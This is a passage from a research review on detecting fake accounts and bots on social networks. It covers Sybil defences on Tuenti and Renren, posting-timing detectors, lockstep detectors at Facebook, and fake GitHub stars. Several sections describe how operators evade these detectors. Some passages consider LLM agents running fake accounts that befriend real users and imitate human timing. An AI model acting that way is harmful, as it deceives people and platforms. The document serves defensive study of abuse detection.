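A successor, *Integro*, tries to detect the fakes that do befriend real users. It predicts from account activity which real users are likely to accept fakes' friend requests and gives those users' links less weight, so that less trust crosses the attack edges. Boshmaf (2016) reports that at Tuenti this raised precision by up to a factor of ten over SybilRank. In the earlier *SybilFence* (2013), Cao and Yang concede that fakes can escape graph-based defences by obtaining many links to real users, and they add users' negative feedback to the calculation.

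### Fakes without fake friends on Renren

On Renren, then China's largest social network with 120 million users, fake accounts hardly clustered together. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied 667,723 accounts that Renren had banned as fakes. About 80% of them had no fake accounts among their friends (the paper's introduction says "more than 70%").

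Most of the others belonged to a single connected group of 63,541 fakes. That group had 134,941 links among its own members and 9,848,881 attack edges, about 155 per fake. Yang and colleagues also doubt that anyone built it on purpose. They listed the friendships of 1,000 members in the order they were created. Links to other fakes appeared at random points in the sequence, whereas an operator who wanted a cluster would have created those links first. The software that operators used to manage fakes targeted popular users, and successful fakes had become popular, so fakes probably befriended each other by accident.

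At ten accepted fakes per attack edge, the guarantee would have allowed 98 million fakes in this group. The group had 63,541, so the guarantee held but was of no use to Renren.

Cao and colleagues attribute the difference between the two networks to Tuenti being open only by invitation. Every fake there started with a link to whoever had invited it, often another fake. This explanation is plausible, but how each team found its fakes also matters. SybilRank finds fakes that have few genuine friends, so the fakes it found at Tuenti were bound to look poorly connected. The Renren sample may have the opposite bias, because about 100,000 of its fakes came from a detector that flagged accounts whose friends did not know each other. But the other 560,000 came from Renren's earlier methods, and nearly ten million attack edges are hard to explain as an effect of sampling.

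Simple measurements did work on Renren. Yang and colleagues derived them from 1,000 fake and 1,000 genuine accounts that volunteers had checked.

| Measurement | Fakes | Genuine users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friend requests sent | Often more than 20 an hour | Below 20 an hour |
| Own requests that recipients accepted | 26% | 79% |
| Clustering among the first 50 friends | 0.0006 | 0.0386 |
| Incoming requests accepted | All of them, for 80% of fakes | Varied widely |

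A rule that combined thresholds for the first three caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the genuine users. (The printed formula reverses the sign for request frequency.) A support vector machine, a standard learning algorithm, did no better. The thresholds were chosen using the same 2,000 accounts, so these figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy. Half of those accounts were fake. If only 1% of a platform's accounts were fake, the same error rates would mean that about 67% of flagged accounts were fake. Renren deployed an adaptive version in August 2010 and used it to help ban about 100,000 accounts in six months.

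The previous section described these as signs of writing to strangers. Renren could measure them because it saw every request, including rejected ones.

### Genuine communities that look like fakes

The assumption that genuine users are well connected is also doubtful. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues tested it on data from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of computer science papers, and found that random walks mixed well within 10 to 20 steps. Later measurements on other networks found slower mixing. The results differ partly because SybilLimit has a preparatory step that repeatedly removes accounts with fewer than five links, which speeds up mixing but can remove many people. When Alvisi, Clement and colleagues applied this step in *SoK* (2013), a survey of these defences, it shrank a network of 92,117 Wikipedia editors to 13,069.

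Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, showed why slow mixing matters. They compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar methods and found that all four essentially ranked the trusted account's own community highest, so a genuine user from another community could rank as low as a fake account.

To measure how divisions among genuine users affect detection, researchers built a network of 512 genuine accounts and rearranged its links, without changing anyone's number of friends, until only five links joined its two halves. They then attached 256 fakes with 40 attack edges. As the halves separated, the AUC of all four methods fell close to 0.5. About 20 of the 40 attack edges would have led to the trusted account's half, so the fakes were easier to reach from there than the genuine users in the other half.

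The same pattern appeared in eight real networks, where the methods did worse the more sharply a network divided into communities (correlation −0.81). On a Facebook network of 514 graduate students, the AUC fell below 0.5 when the simulated attack edges were close to the trusted account, meaning the methods ranked fakes above genuine users.

SybilRank partly addresses this criticism by starting from trusted accounts in many communities. In simulations with five communities, Cao and colleagues found that it ranked accounts more accurately when each community had trusted accounts than when one community had them all. Genuine users in a small community with no trusted account are still at risk of a low ranking.

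Alvisi and colleagues asked how many attack edges it takes to remove the bottleneck, which they measured by conductance. A group's conductance is the number of links leaving the group divided by the sum of its members' friend counts. A graph's conductance is the lowest value for any group with at most half of the whole graph's total friend count, so a low value means that a bottleneck exists somewhere. The researchers took a Facebook graph of 63,392 people, added an exact copy to represent the fakes, and joined the two with attack edges.

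| Attack edges | Per fake | Estimated conductance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, genuine users only | – | 0.020 |
| 8,119 | 0.13 | 0.005 |
| 81,434 | 1.3 | 0.020 |

With 1.3 attack edges per fake, the boundary between fakes and people was no narrower than existing boundaries between groups of people. The fakes on Renren had over a hundred times as many attack edges each.

When Alvisi and colleagues simulated the Renren pattern on the same Facebook graph, with isolated fakes that each had many attack edges, five defences all did worse than guessing, with AUCs between 0.34 and 0.49. This is probably because a short walk reaches an account with friends all over the network more easily than it reaches an ordinary person with one circle of friends. The five did not include SybilRank, but they did include ACL, a refined version of the same short-walk approach.

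### The price of an attack edge

The guarantee depends on attack edges being hard to obtain. Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues tested this in *The Socialbot Network* (2011) by running 102 automated accounts on Facebook for eight weeks. The accounts sent 8,570 friend requests, and people accepted 3,055 of them, about 30 per bot. Among randomly chosen strangers, 19.3% accepted. The rate rose to 54.6% among friends of people who had already accepted, and reached 80% where the bot and the recipient had many friends in common. Facebook blocked only 20 of the accounts, all after users reported them as spam.

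The bots were crude by present standards and posted random quotations from a website. Boshmaf and colleagues mention that similar bots were on sale for up to $29 each. If a purchased bot did as well as theirs, each attack edge would have cost about a dollar, excluding running costs.

Cao and colleagues knew of this experiment and replied that SybilRank was meant for large attacks with cheap accounts, whose operators lacked the resources to befriend many real users. They also suggested that a platform could run SybilRank only on close relationships.

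Alvisi and colleagues proposed to combine the graph methods with a check on acceptance rates like Renren's. If genuine users accept a share p of a fake's requests, and the platform flags any account whose overall rate is below T, then a fake that escapes the flag must have at least

(T − p) / (p × (1 − T))

links to other fakes for every attack edge. Suppose p is 10% and T is 50%. Ten requests to genuine users produce one attack edge. An overall rate of 50% then requires eight more requests that are certain to succeed, since 9 out of 18 is half. (Alvisi and colleagues say seven, because they read the fraction as a share of all links.) Only other fakes are certain to accept, so the check pushes fakes into the kind of cluster that SybilRank can find.

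The table applies the formula to the acceptance rates measured on Renren and Facebook, with T at 50%.

| Acceptance rate among genuine users | Source of the rate | Fake friends needed per attack edge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Example by Alvisi and colleagues | 8 |
| 19.3% | Strangers on Facebook | 3.2 |
| 26% | Fakes on Renren | 1.8 |
| 54.6% | Friends of earlier acceptors on Facebook | None |

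The check quickly gets weaker as people accept more of the fake accounts' friend requests, and it has no effect once they accept more than 50%. A platform could raise the threshold T, but that could flag genuine users. On Renren, genuine users had an average of only 79% of their requests accepted, and some were well below that.

### If LLM agents can make friends cheaply

LLM agents can hardly weaken the formal guarantee on an open network, because little of it was left. It guarantees nothing once fake accounts average 0.1 genuine friends each, and they averaged 30 in the Facebook experiment and about 155 in Renren's largest group. Trust-spreading methods had already failed on the most active accounts in the Facebook test by Breuer and colleagues.

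SybilRank's practical success at Tuenti is more vulnerable to LLM agents. It worked there because most operators made fakes in bulk and didn't try to befriend real people. An LLM agent could befriend real people from thousands of accounts at once. If each account gained even a few dozen real friends, far fewer fakes would rank at the bottom, where the reviewers look.

It is uncertain how many friends such an agent would win. All the acceptance rates above date from 2010 and 2011, and the romance-scam experiment described earlier did not test friend requests. Many people decide on a friend request from the profile and the list of mutual friends before any conversation, so fluent writing may not help much. People may also accept fewer requests than they did in 2011 if they come to suspect that any stranger could be a machine.

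Agents probably do the most damage to the fallback of counting only close relationships. Viswanath and colleagues pointed out that people exchange messages with only a small fraction of their friends, so records of activity could separate real ties from links made carelessly. That was a good idea in 2010, when keeping up conversations with thousands of strangers required a large staff. An agent that remembers birthdays and answers every message would produce the same record of activity as a close friend.

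*Integro* must predict better than chance which users will accept fakes, and it learns to do this from users who have accepted them before. If agents also gain acceptance from users who used to be careful, its predictions get worse, and retraining it meets the same obstacle as retraining SybilEdge.

Some links would still be hard for an operator to obtain. SybilGuard originally required that two people trust each other in real life, and an agent cannot meet anyone in person. Invitations like Tuenti's are a weaker form of this requirement, since the platform can trace each new account to an existing one and hold that account responsible. But a strict rule of this kind also shuts out genuine people who know few other members, as the loss of 86% of the Wikipedia editors shows. It would also fail to detect an agent that runs a real person's account with her permission, because the agent inherits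 all her friends.

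## The timing of automated posts and retweets on Twitter

Timing should be the easiest part of interaction structure to fake, because an operator decides alone when an account posts but needs other people's consent to make friends. Many operators have not tried to fake it, though, and some timing patterns take much more effort to fake than others. Most of the research uses data from Twitter (now X), which recorded every post to the second.

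### Gaps between posts

Promo, the forum account, wrote to strangers at exact ten-minute intervals. The coefficient of variation (CV) measures this kind of regularity. It is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's actions, divided by their mean:

CV = σ / μ

Suppose two accounts each post five times in 16 hours. One leaves gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 4 hours, so its standard deviation and its CV are both 0. The other leaves gaps of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 15.7 hours. Its mean gap is also 4 hours, but its standard deviation is

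σ = √((3 × 3.9² + 11.7²) / 4) ≈ 6.8 hours

and its CV is about 1.7. Purely random posting, in which a post is equally likely at every moment, gives a CV of about 1. People tend to score higher because they post in bursts and then stay away. For the four Twitter users whose gaps it plots, *Understanding the Heavy Tailed Dynamics in Human Behavior* (2015) found far more very long gaps than random posting would produce.

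A coefficient of variation (CV) near 0 for the gaps between posts is good evidence of software, but a high CV is poor evidence of a person because software that works in batches also acts in bursts. *Form Without Function* (2026) suggests that AI agents on the social network Moltbook do this. Pozzana and Ferrara (2020), in *Measuring Bot and Human Behavioral Dynamics*, note that the most sophisticated bots already drew their gaps from long-tailed distributions to avoid detection.

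The average gap between retweets can also mislead. *Characterizing Retweet Bots* (2021) studied bots whose retweets are sold by vendors on a black market. These bots typically waited about an hour between retweets, regardless of how many they posted, while people tended to retweet faster. But the average of the accounts' median gaps was 69 minutes for bots and 253 minutes for people, presumably because a minority of people retweeted very rarely.

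### Round minutes and daily sleep

The CV ignores the time of day, which can be just as revealing. If a person posts 600 times, about ten posts should fall in each of the 60 minutes of the hour. Software that posts on the hour and the half hour puts 300 posts in each of two minutes. The same test works for seconds within a minute. *It Doesn't Break Just on Twitter* (2014) describes an account that tweeted exactly every 30 minutes during a news event, and cites earlier research that found such accounts very likely to be automated.

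In tweets from the 2017 French presidential election, Pozzana and Ferrara found peaks in the distribution of gaps between an account's tweets at 10, 15 and 30 minutes. The peaks were much stronger for bots, but they also appeared for accounts labelled as human. Some of those accounts may have belonged to people who used scheduling tools, and others may have been mislabelled bots.

People also have to sleep. Discover's *Statistics catch Twitter bots in the act* quotes a study in which personal accounts grew more active through the day and peaked at 9 pm. In *The Times They Are Rarely A-Changin'*, Kates, Tucker and colleagues (2021) built an hourly baseline from about 25,000 Twitter users in six time zones. They had to use accounts with known locations. A detector that checks for sleep also needs each account's location, because 3 am in Rome is early evening in Los Angeles.

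Some operators had already copied the daily rhythm of human users by 2013. *Five Incidents, One Theme* (2013) examined two spam campaigns, one in Russia and one in Mexico, in which spam peaked at the same hours as genuine tweets. But the spam also spiked at 5 minutes past the hour in Russia and 15 minutes past in Mexico, which suggests that a scheduler was posting it.

### A model of human gaps

Costa, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2015), in *RSC*, modelled human timing as a whole. They collected 36 million time stamps from about 28,000 Reddit and Twitter users and found four patterns:

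- Some gaps are extremely long.
- Gaps cluster around two typical lengths, which on Twitter were about one minute and three hours.
- Nights add further peaks, for example at 24 and 48 hours.
- Long gaps tend to follow long gaps, and short gaps tend to follow short ones.

In their model, whose name stands for Rest-Sleep-and-Comment, a simulated user switches between an active and a resting state, and sleeps at night. While the user is awake, the model draws each wait from an exponential distribution whose mean is

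ρ × (previous wait) + 1/λ

where 1/λ is a base wait and ρ sets how strongly one wait affects the next. If ρ is 0.5 and the base wait is 10 minutes, the next wait averages 11 minutes after a 2-minute gap and 40 minutes after an hour's gap.

The detector sorts the gaps between an account's posts into bins by length, simulates the same number of gaps with the model, and adds up the differences between the real and simulated counts in each bin. A large total suggests a bot. Costa and colleagues tried this on 1,353 people and 64 bots on Twitter, all labelled by hand, and used half the accounts for training. Precision was above 94% at a recall above 70%.

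Only 4.5% of these accounts were bots, which is closer to real conditions than the balanced samples in many other tests. If 1% of accounts were bots, the same error rates would give a precision of about 77%. That is very good for a method that uses only time stamps, but the estimate is based on just one or two people wrongly flagged as bots. On Reddit, where the sample had only 37 bots, recall was 47% at a precision of 96%.

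### Changes within a session

People's behaviour also changes while they are online. Pozzana and Ferrara studied sessions of 20 to 25 tweets, defining a session as a run of tweets with no gap longer than an hour. As sessions went on, people replied to and mentioned others more often. In the French election data, they also retweeted more and wrote shorter tweets. Bots showed no such trends. People's behaviour may change because they get tired, or because they have read more posts that they want to react to.

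The researchers labeled the French data with Botometer, counting the accounts with the top 5% of scores as bots. As the first section described, Botometer makes large errors on known humans. But people's replies and mentions also increased in a second dataset with human labels, which contained 5,000 bots from three spam campaigns and 3,500 genuine users.

On this second dataset, a classifier that judged individual tweets by features such as their length and number of links reached an AUC of 0.83. It reached 0.97 when the researchers added a session identifier, the session's length and the tweet's position in the session. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the human trends. Few of the bots' sessions had between 10 and 50 tweets, so session length alone may have been enough to identify these particular campaigns. Tweets from the same account could also appear in both the training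 and the test data.

### RTbust and the delay before a retweet

A retweet has two time stamps, its own and that of the original post. Suppose Ana opens Twitter at 9:00 and scrolls down from the newest post. At 9:01, 9:02 and 9:04 she retweets posts from 8:58, 8:50 and 8:35. The delays between post and retweet are 3, 12 and 29 minutes, and they grow because she reaches older posts as she scrolls.

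Mazza, Cresci and colleagues (2019), in *RTBUST*, plotted the time of each retweet against the time of the original. Genuine users mostly retweeted soon after the original appeared, with occasional short runs of growing delays like Ana's. Three other patterns looked automated:

- **Straight line:** the account retweets almost everything within seconds.
- **Triangle:** the account works in sessions of nearly equal length, and in each one retweets only posts published since about the start of that session.
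- **Waterfall:** the account repeatedly works its way back through long stretches of old posts.

Their detector, RTbust, does not look for these three patterns in particular. It looks for any pattern that many accounts share, in three steps:

1. It writes each account's history as a series with one entry per second. If the account retweets something in that second, the entry is the publication time of the original, in seconds since the start of the data. Otherwise it is 0. A negative number then replaces each run of zeros and gives its length. If an account retweets a post from second 240 at second 300, and one from second 200 at second 360, its series begins −300, 240, −59, 200.
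2. A neural network called a variational autoencoder compresses each series into eight numbers, from which a second network tries to reconstruct it. To do this well, the eight numbers have to capture whatever regularities the series contains.
3. A clustering algorithm looks for dense groups of more than ten accounts with similar numbers. RTbust labels every account in such a group as a bot and all the others as human.

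The last step assumes that people differ from one another more than the bots in a botnet do. A lone bot with its own rhythm would therefore pass as human.

The data covered all 9,989,819 retweets in Italian from 17 to 30 June 2018, made by 1.4 million users. The researchers kept only the 63,762 accounts that averaged between 2 and 50 retweets a day. This removed about 95% of all users, including the most active accounts, which were mostly obvious and harmless bots. The researchers then labelled about 1,000 accounts by hand, 51% of them as bots.

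The table gives results for these labelled accounts. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), and is high only if both are high.

| Method | Evidence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTbust | Retweet timing, compressed by the neural network | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Social fingerprinting | Sequences of actions that accounts share | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| RTbust with simpler compression | Retweet timing, compressed by principal component analysis | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
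| RTbust without compression | Twelve hand-picked statistics | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Botometer | More than 1,000 features of each account | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Threshold on activity | Number of retweets per unit of time | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The two simpler versions of RTbust were hardly more precise than flagging every account, which would have given a precision of 0.51. The twelve statistics included the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between retweets, from which the CV is calculated. These bots were evidently too varied or too carefully designed for simple summaries to detect. The neural network did find a difference, but people cannot interpret its eight numbers, so a moderator could not tell a suspended user what the evidence was. Mazza and colleagues suggest showing the plots instead.

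The score of 0.87 is probably somewhat too high because, although RTbust learns without labels, the researchers chose the settings that worked best on the labelled accounts. The false-positive rate was about 6%, so precision would fall to about 11% on a platform where 1% of accounts are bots.

RTbust also found two groups among the unlabelled accounts. One had 44 accounts that retweeted almost nothing but Peugeot Italia, Citroën Italia and a motoring account. The other had almost 300, which promoted the Italian pop singer Valerio Scanu. Mazza and colleagues identify both as botnets. It is hard to see why hundreds of devoted fans would produce the triangle and waterfall patterns, even if they retweeted only their idol.

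### How much an account's behaviour changes

*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) combines the labelled accounts from the RTbust study with 13 other collections, for a total of 32,056 bots and 42,773 people. Its method writes an account's actions as a string. An account that replies, posts and retweets, with long pauses in between, becomes p.T.r. A second string records what the posts contain, such as text, links or images.

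The best version cuts the strings into pieces of four symbols and compares each piece with everything before it. It measures the difference by how well the two compress together:

distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

C is a string's size after compression, and xy is x followed by y. If x and y each compress to 20 bytes and xy to 23, the distance is 3/20, or 0.15, and the account has hardly changed. If xy compresses to 38 bytes, the distance is 0.9.

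People changed moderately, while bots tended to change either very little or very much. Ariyarathne and colleagues suggest that the bots that changed very much may have had a new purpose or may have been avoiding detection. A classifier that used only the distribution of these distances reached an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for Botometer, which uses over 1,000 features. But 49% of the people came from a collection of celebrities and 46% of the bots from a single collection, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise those two groups.

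The study also included a botnet of 1,140 accounts that used ChatGPT to write their posts. Their actions changed about as much as people's did, but they differed more clearly in content, which they varied more than people did. The classifier, which had access to both actions and content, reached an F1 of 0.94 on this botnet. A method that compared posting times across accounts reached 0.99, so timing was still enough to detect the accounts as a group.

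### Request timing of AI web agents

AI agents that browse the web have distinctive timing. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a test website and recorded visits by six agent systems, three conventional web crawlers and 30 people. Each system made 30 visits. The agents were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and three open-source systems that all used the language model GPT-5.4-mini.

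Claude sent requests quickly and consistently, and Gemini sent them slowly but evenly. ChatGPT alternated between short bursts and long pauses. AutoGen, one of the open-source systems, paused longest between actions on the page, probably because it calls the language model before each action.

A classifier that used only request timing identified which of ten kinds of visitor made the requests in 85.7% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. It could usually tell the three open-source systems apart even though they used the same model. Timing therefore appears to reflect the software around the model more than the model itself. But Kang and colleagues did not run one system with different models, so they could not measure how much the model contributes.

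The classifier was worst at recognising people, with an F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.72 to 0.95 for the agents. It also needed the timing of a complete visit to work well, and after the first few requests its average F1 was only about 0.3. Mouse and keyboard behaviour identified every agent and person, but only the website's owner can record it. These results come from one website and one set of instructions. Web requests also differ from social media posts, since an agent that reads for ten minutes and posts once would leave a single time stamp on a social network.

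### People who look automated

Scheduling tools such as HootSuite let people write posts in advance and publish them at chosen times. The timing of these posts correctly indicates automation, even though a person wrote them. In *Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts*, Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues (2012) call accounts that fall between human and bot "cyborgs."

Accounts that mix human and automated activity can look almost fully automated. *A language framework for modeling social media account behavior* compares a person, a bot and a mixed, or "cyborg", account that the researchers set up to post news threads. Between pauses of more than a minute, the person averaged 1.35 actions, the cyborg 3.88 and the bot 4.0.

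Radziwill and Benton (2016), in *Bot or Not?*, plotted the gap before each tweet against the gap after it for a small set of accounts and judged the plots by eye. They classified Donald Trump's account as a bot, largely because it tweeted so often. Their sample had 1,787 of his tweets and 114 each from Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders. A bot that imitated a teenage girl had the same pattern as two real teenagers. Busy public figures are a recurring problem, and Digital Trends' *Cambridge study finds that celebrity Twitter accounts act like bots* reports a similar result. A celebrity's staff may post in shifts and use scheduling tools, which removes the irregular gaps and the overnight breaks.

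### How well timing signals resist imitation

Adding a small random delay to scheduled posts leaves them highly regular. If a bot posts every four hours on the hour and adds a random delay of up to five minutes, its posts no longer share the same second, but they all fall within the first five minutes of an hour, and the CV of the gaps is only about 0.01. Even delays of up to four hours would give a CV of about 0.4, well below the value of 1 for random posting. Operators can avoid detection by the CV if they draw the gaps, rather than the delays, from a long-tailed distribution, as some did by 2020. RSC is harder to evade, but it can only flag gaps that differ from its own simulations, so it offers little protection against someone who knows the model.

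A rough imitation of daily sleep is easy, as the campaigns in Russia and Mexico showed, but it reduces output. An account that posts every ten minutes makes 144 posts a day, or 96 if it stops for eight hours, so its operator needs 50% more accounts to publish the same amount. Retweet delays involve a similar trade-off, because retweeting within seconds is conspicuous but waiting longer delays the post's promotion.

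Imitating a person's whole daily life probably takes much more effort. The account would have to post at hours that fit its supposed location, react to events when people there would hear of them, and change its behaviour during a session, all for months. None of these studies measured how much effort this would take. Kang and colleagues rate the effort of imitating human request timing as moderate, but did not test this.

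Fluent writing does not directly help a bot imitate human timing, since time stamps contain no text and a program without a language model can choose the gaps between posts just as well. But an LLM agent could make some of the subtler patterns easier to imitate. If it reads a feed and decides what to answer, its retweet delays and its shift towards replies might come to resemble a person's without anyone programming them. When it reads would still depend on the software that starts it.

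Timing will probably still help detect bots run by careless operators. But as more people let agents post for them, detectors that rely on timing will flag more accounts whose owners aren't trying to deceive anyone.

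## Groups of accounts acting in step on Facebook and GitHub

A seller of Facebook likes can give each account believable timing and still leave a pattern that is visible only across accounts. A user can like a given Page (the public profile of a business, band or politician) only once, so an order for 1,000 likes takes 1,000 accounts. Accounts take money or effort to obtain, so the seller reuses them for the next customer, and customers usually want their likes within days. This produces lockstep behaviour, in which a group of accounts acts on the same targets at nearly the same times.

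Suppose five accounts like three Pages on these days of the month:

| Account | Bakery | Band | Gym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K | 3 | 11 | 20 |
| L | 3 | 12 | 20 |
| M | 4 | 11 | 21 |
| N | 3 | 27 | – |
| O | 16 | 11 | 2 |

Any one of these rows could belong to an ordinary person, but K, L and M liked each of the three Pages within a day of one another. O liked the same Pages, but mostly at different times, and N matched the group only on the bakery's Page.

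### CopyCatch

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) defines a group as suspicious if it has at least n users and m Pages, every user liked every Page, and the likes for each Page fall within one time window of a fixed length. With n = 3, m = 3 and a two-day window, K, L and M qualify. Each Page has its own window, so they qualify even though the bakery got its likes more than two weeks before the gym. Facebook used a looser version that requires each user to match only a certain share of the Pages.

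Finding the largest such group is computationally infeasible on a network of a billion users, so CopyCatch searches outwards from many random starting points:

1. It picks a random like, and that like's Page and time give the first window.
2. It finds the users who liked the Page within the window.
3. It looks for other Pages that many of these users also liked at about the same time as one another, and keeps the best m.
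4. It centres each window on the average time of the group's likes and checks again which users match enough of the Pages.
5. It repeats the last two steps for a few rounds and keeps the group if at least n users remain.

If the search starts from L's like of the band, it first finds K, L, M and O. Once it adds the bakery and the gym, it drops O.

Facebook ran CopyCatch regularly on billions of likes. In February 2013, investigators examined 22 randomly chosen groups that it had flagged and found that all of them involved deceit. Fake accounts were responsible for only five of the groups. Malicious browser extensions were responsible for 13, using real people's accounts to like Pages without their knowledge. SybilRank would have little chance of finding such accounts, because they have real friends. Finding no errors in 22 groups is impressive, but with a sample that small, the true error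 rate could still be as high as about 13%.

Facebook removed some of these users' recent likes and blocked them from liking Pages for a month. The number of users caught fell over about three months, which Beutel and colleagues interpret as a decline in fake likes. The number caught would also have fallen if sellers had learned to stay below the thresholds.

### The limit on staying below CopyCatch's thresholds

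Beutel and colleagues also calculated how much a seller can do without forming a suspicious group. They assume that the seller fills each order with as many accounts as possible and that Facebook catches every group that fits the definition. With N accounts and M Pages, the seller can then deliver at once at most

(m − 1)N + (n − 1)M − (n − 1)(m − 1)

likes. Facebook keeps its settings secret, so the paper illustrates the limit with n = 20, m = 5 and a window of one week. Suppose a seller with 1,000 accounts has 100 customers who each want 1,000 likes. The first four Pages can receive all 1,000, because a suspicious group needs five Pages. On every later Page, a twentieth account would complete a group, so the other 96 Pages get 19 likes each. (The paper rounds these figures to five Pages and 20 likes.) The total is 5,824 likes, compared with the 100,000 that the customers ordered.

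After that, each Page can gain at most 19 likes a week, so an order for 1,000 would take about a year. Pausing between orders does not help, because four Pages from January and one from July still count as five. This holds only if the data go back to January, and the paper's datasets covered weeks to several months.

The limit applies only to a seller who fills orders in this greedy way. A cleverer assignment of accounts to Pages might deliver more likes, but Beutel and colleagues could not say how many more. This is a version of a problem that the mathematician Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951 and that was still open in 2013. For realistic numbers, the best general formula they knew gave a ceiling higher than the total number of possible likes. The limit also rises with the number of accounts, by four likes per additional account in this example. In tests on artificial data, a single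 run of the search found nearly all members of large groups but often missed groups barely big enough to count.

### SynchroTrap

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) presented SynchroTrap in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*. Unlike CopyCatch, it can handle actions that an account can repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. The researchers point out that operators pay for computers as well as accounts, so they often run many accounts from few internet addresses. In one case, 450 accounts that advertised diet pills uploaded their photos from a small set of addresses over a week.

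SynchroTrap treats each kind of action separately and works in four steps:

1. It records every action as an account, a time and an object, which is either the target or the internet address.
2. It counts two accounts' actions as matched if they share an object and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour.
3. It computes each pair's similarity over a week, as matched actions / (actions of the first + actions of the second − matched actions).
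4. It links every pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and each connected set of accounts becomes a cluster. It discards clusters below 200 accounts.

If two Instagram accounts each follow ten people in a week and eight of the follows match, their similarity is 8 / (10 + 10 − 8), or 0.67. SynchroTrap can compute this at Facebook's scale because it compares only accounts that share an object.

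The table shows what SynchroTrap found at Facebook and Instagram in August 2013. Facebook's security team measured precision by inspecting random samples of the flagged accounts.

| Action | Campaigns | Accounts | Actions | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liking Pages | 201 | 730,000 | 357 million | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 65 million | 99.7% |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 4 million | 100% |
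| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 48 million | 100% |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 29 million | 100% |

These figures come from accounts flagged on a live platform, so they reflect how rare malicious accounts are. Few detectors of any kind have done as well. But the study could not measure how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed, and many of those it caught were conspicuous. The accounts in the first row averaged about 490 likes each in a month.

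Facebook's other defences had caught only about 253,000 of these accounts, though Facebook had no earlier detector for app installs or photo uploads to use as a comparison. Cao and colleagues also ran SybilRank on Facebook's friendship graph. Of the accounts that SynchroTrap had flagged for installing apps, 80% were in the lowest quarter of the ranking, but others ranked in the middle or near the top. Malware had taken over 43% of the app-installing accounts that the security team classified, and only 29% were fake. The percentages in that breakdown are all multiples of one fourteenth, so the sample was probably very small.

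The paper claims that SynchroTrap limits an operator's actions even if the operator has unlimited accounts, because accounts must have sufficiently different schedules to avoid detection and a week contains only so many. However, with 168 one-hour windows in a week, the formula allows about 10⁴⁹ accounts per target, which is too many to be a practical limit. In practice, SynchroTrap's protection comes from the difficulty of spreading out the accounts' actions.

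### FRAUDAR and links to popular targets

Unrelated actions lower the similarity that SynchroTrap computes. If each of the two Instagram accounts also followed ten celebrities, with no further matches, their similarity would fall from 0.67 to 8 / (20 + 20 − 8), or 0.25. Researchers call these extra links camouflage. On a hijacked account, the owner's activity already serves as camouflage, so the attacker doesn't have to add any.

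Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed a score that camouflage cannot lower. The score belongs to a group of accounts and targets:

score = Σ 1 / ln(d + 5) / (number of accounts + number of targets)

The sum runs over the links inside the group, and for each link, d is the total number of links its target receives, so a link to a popular target counts for less. Without this discount, the densest groups in many networks would be popular accounts and their followers.

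Suppose 50 accounts all follow the same 20 customers, and each customer also has 50 genuine followers. Each of the 1,000 links then counts for 1 / ln(105), or about 0.215, and the group's score is 215 / 70, or 3.07. If the 20 targets were pop stars with a million followers each, the group's score would be only 1.03.

Now the 50 accounts also follow ten pop stars each. The share of their links that goes to customers falls from 100% to 67%, but the score stays at 3.07 because the new links lie outside the group and don't change how popular the customers are. This works only if the discount depends on the target. If it depended on how many links an account had made, the account could lower its own score by following more people.

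FRAUDAR starts with the whole network, repeatedly removes the account or target that contributes least to the score, and returns the highest-scoring group it found along the way. Hooi and colleagues prove that this group's score is at least half the highest possible, which also limits how many links a fraudulent group can have undetected. Using TripAdvisor reviews, they calculated that 50 fake accounts reviewing between 100 and 1,000 products would have to leave out more than 98% of the possible reviews to avoid detection. The accounts would then average less than one fake review per product, which would be of little use to a customer.

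The guarantee is strong for TripAdvisor because its genuine reviewers form no dense groups. Hooi and colleagues note that a fraudulent group much sparser than the densest honest ones will probably escape. Of the four networks they analysed, Amazon's was the hardest to protect. The calculation also assumes that at least half of each customer's links are fake. FRAUDAR is much less likely to flag a celebrity who buys a few thousand followers, because links to a popular target count for little. It also ignores time, which a successor, *HoloScope* (2017), takes into account by looking for sudden bursts.

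The largest test used a July 2009 snapshot of Twitter with 1.47 billion links. FRAUDAR found 4,031 accounts that followed, on average, 68% of the same 4,313 accounts. Hooi and colleagues examined a sample by hand without knowing which accounts FRAUDAR had flagged. They judged 57% of the flagged followers to be fraudulent, or found them deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of a control group with similar follower counts. They also found that 41% of the flagged followers had advertised one of two services that sold followers, which almost nobody in the control groups had done.

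This is good evidence that follower-buying linked the group, but 57% precision is too low for a platform to ban people. Some of the other 43% may have been people who follow everyone back, whom Ghosh and colleagues found in large numbers on Twitter in the same year.

### Fake stars on GitHub

GitHub is the main site where programmers publish software, in project folders called repositories. Users can give a repository a star to bookmark or recommend it, and programmers and investors treat the number of stars as a sign of quality. *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024), an early version of the largest study of the trade in stars, lists seven sellers who charged between $0.10 and $1.62 a star. Four of them delivered within hours.

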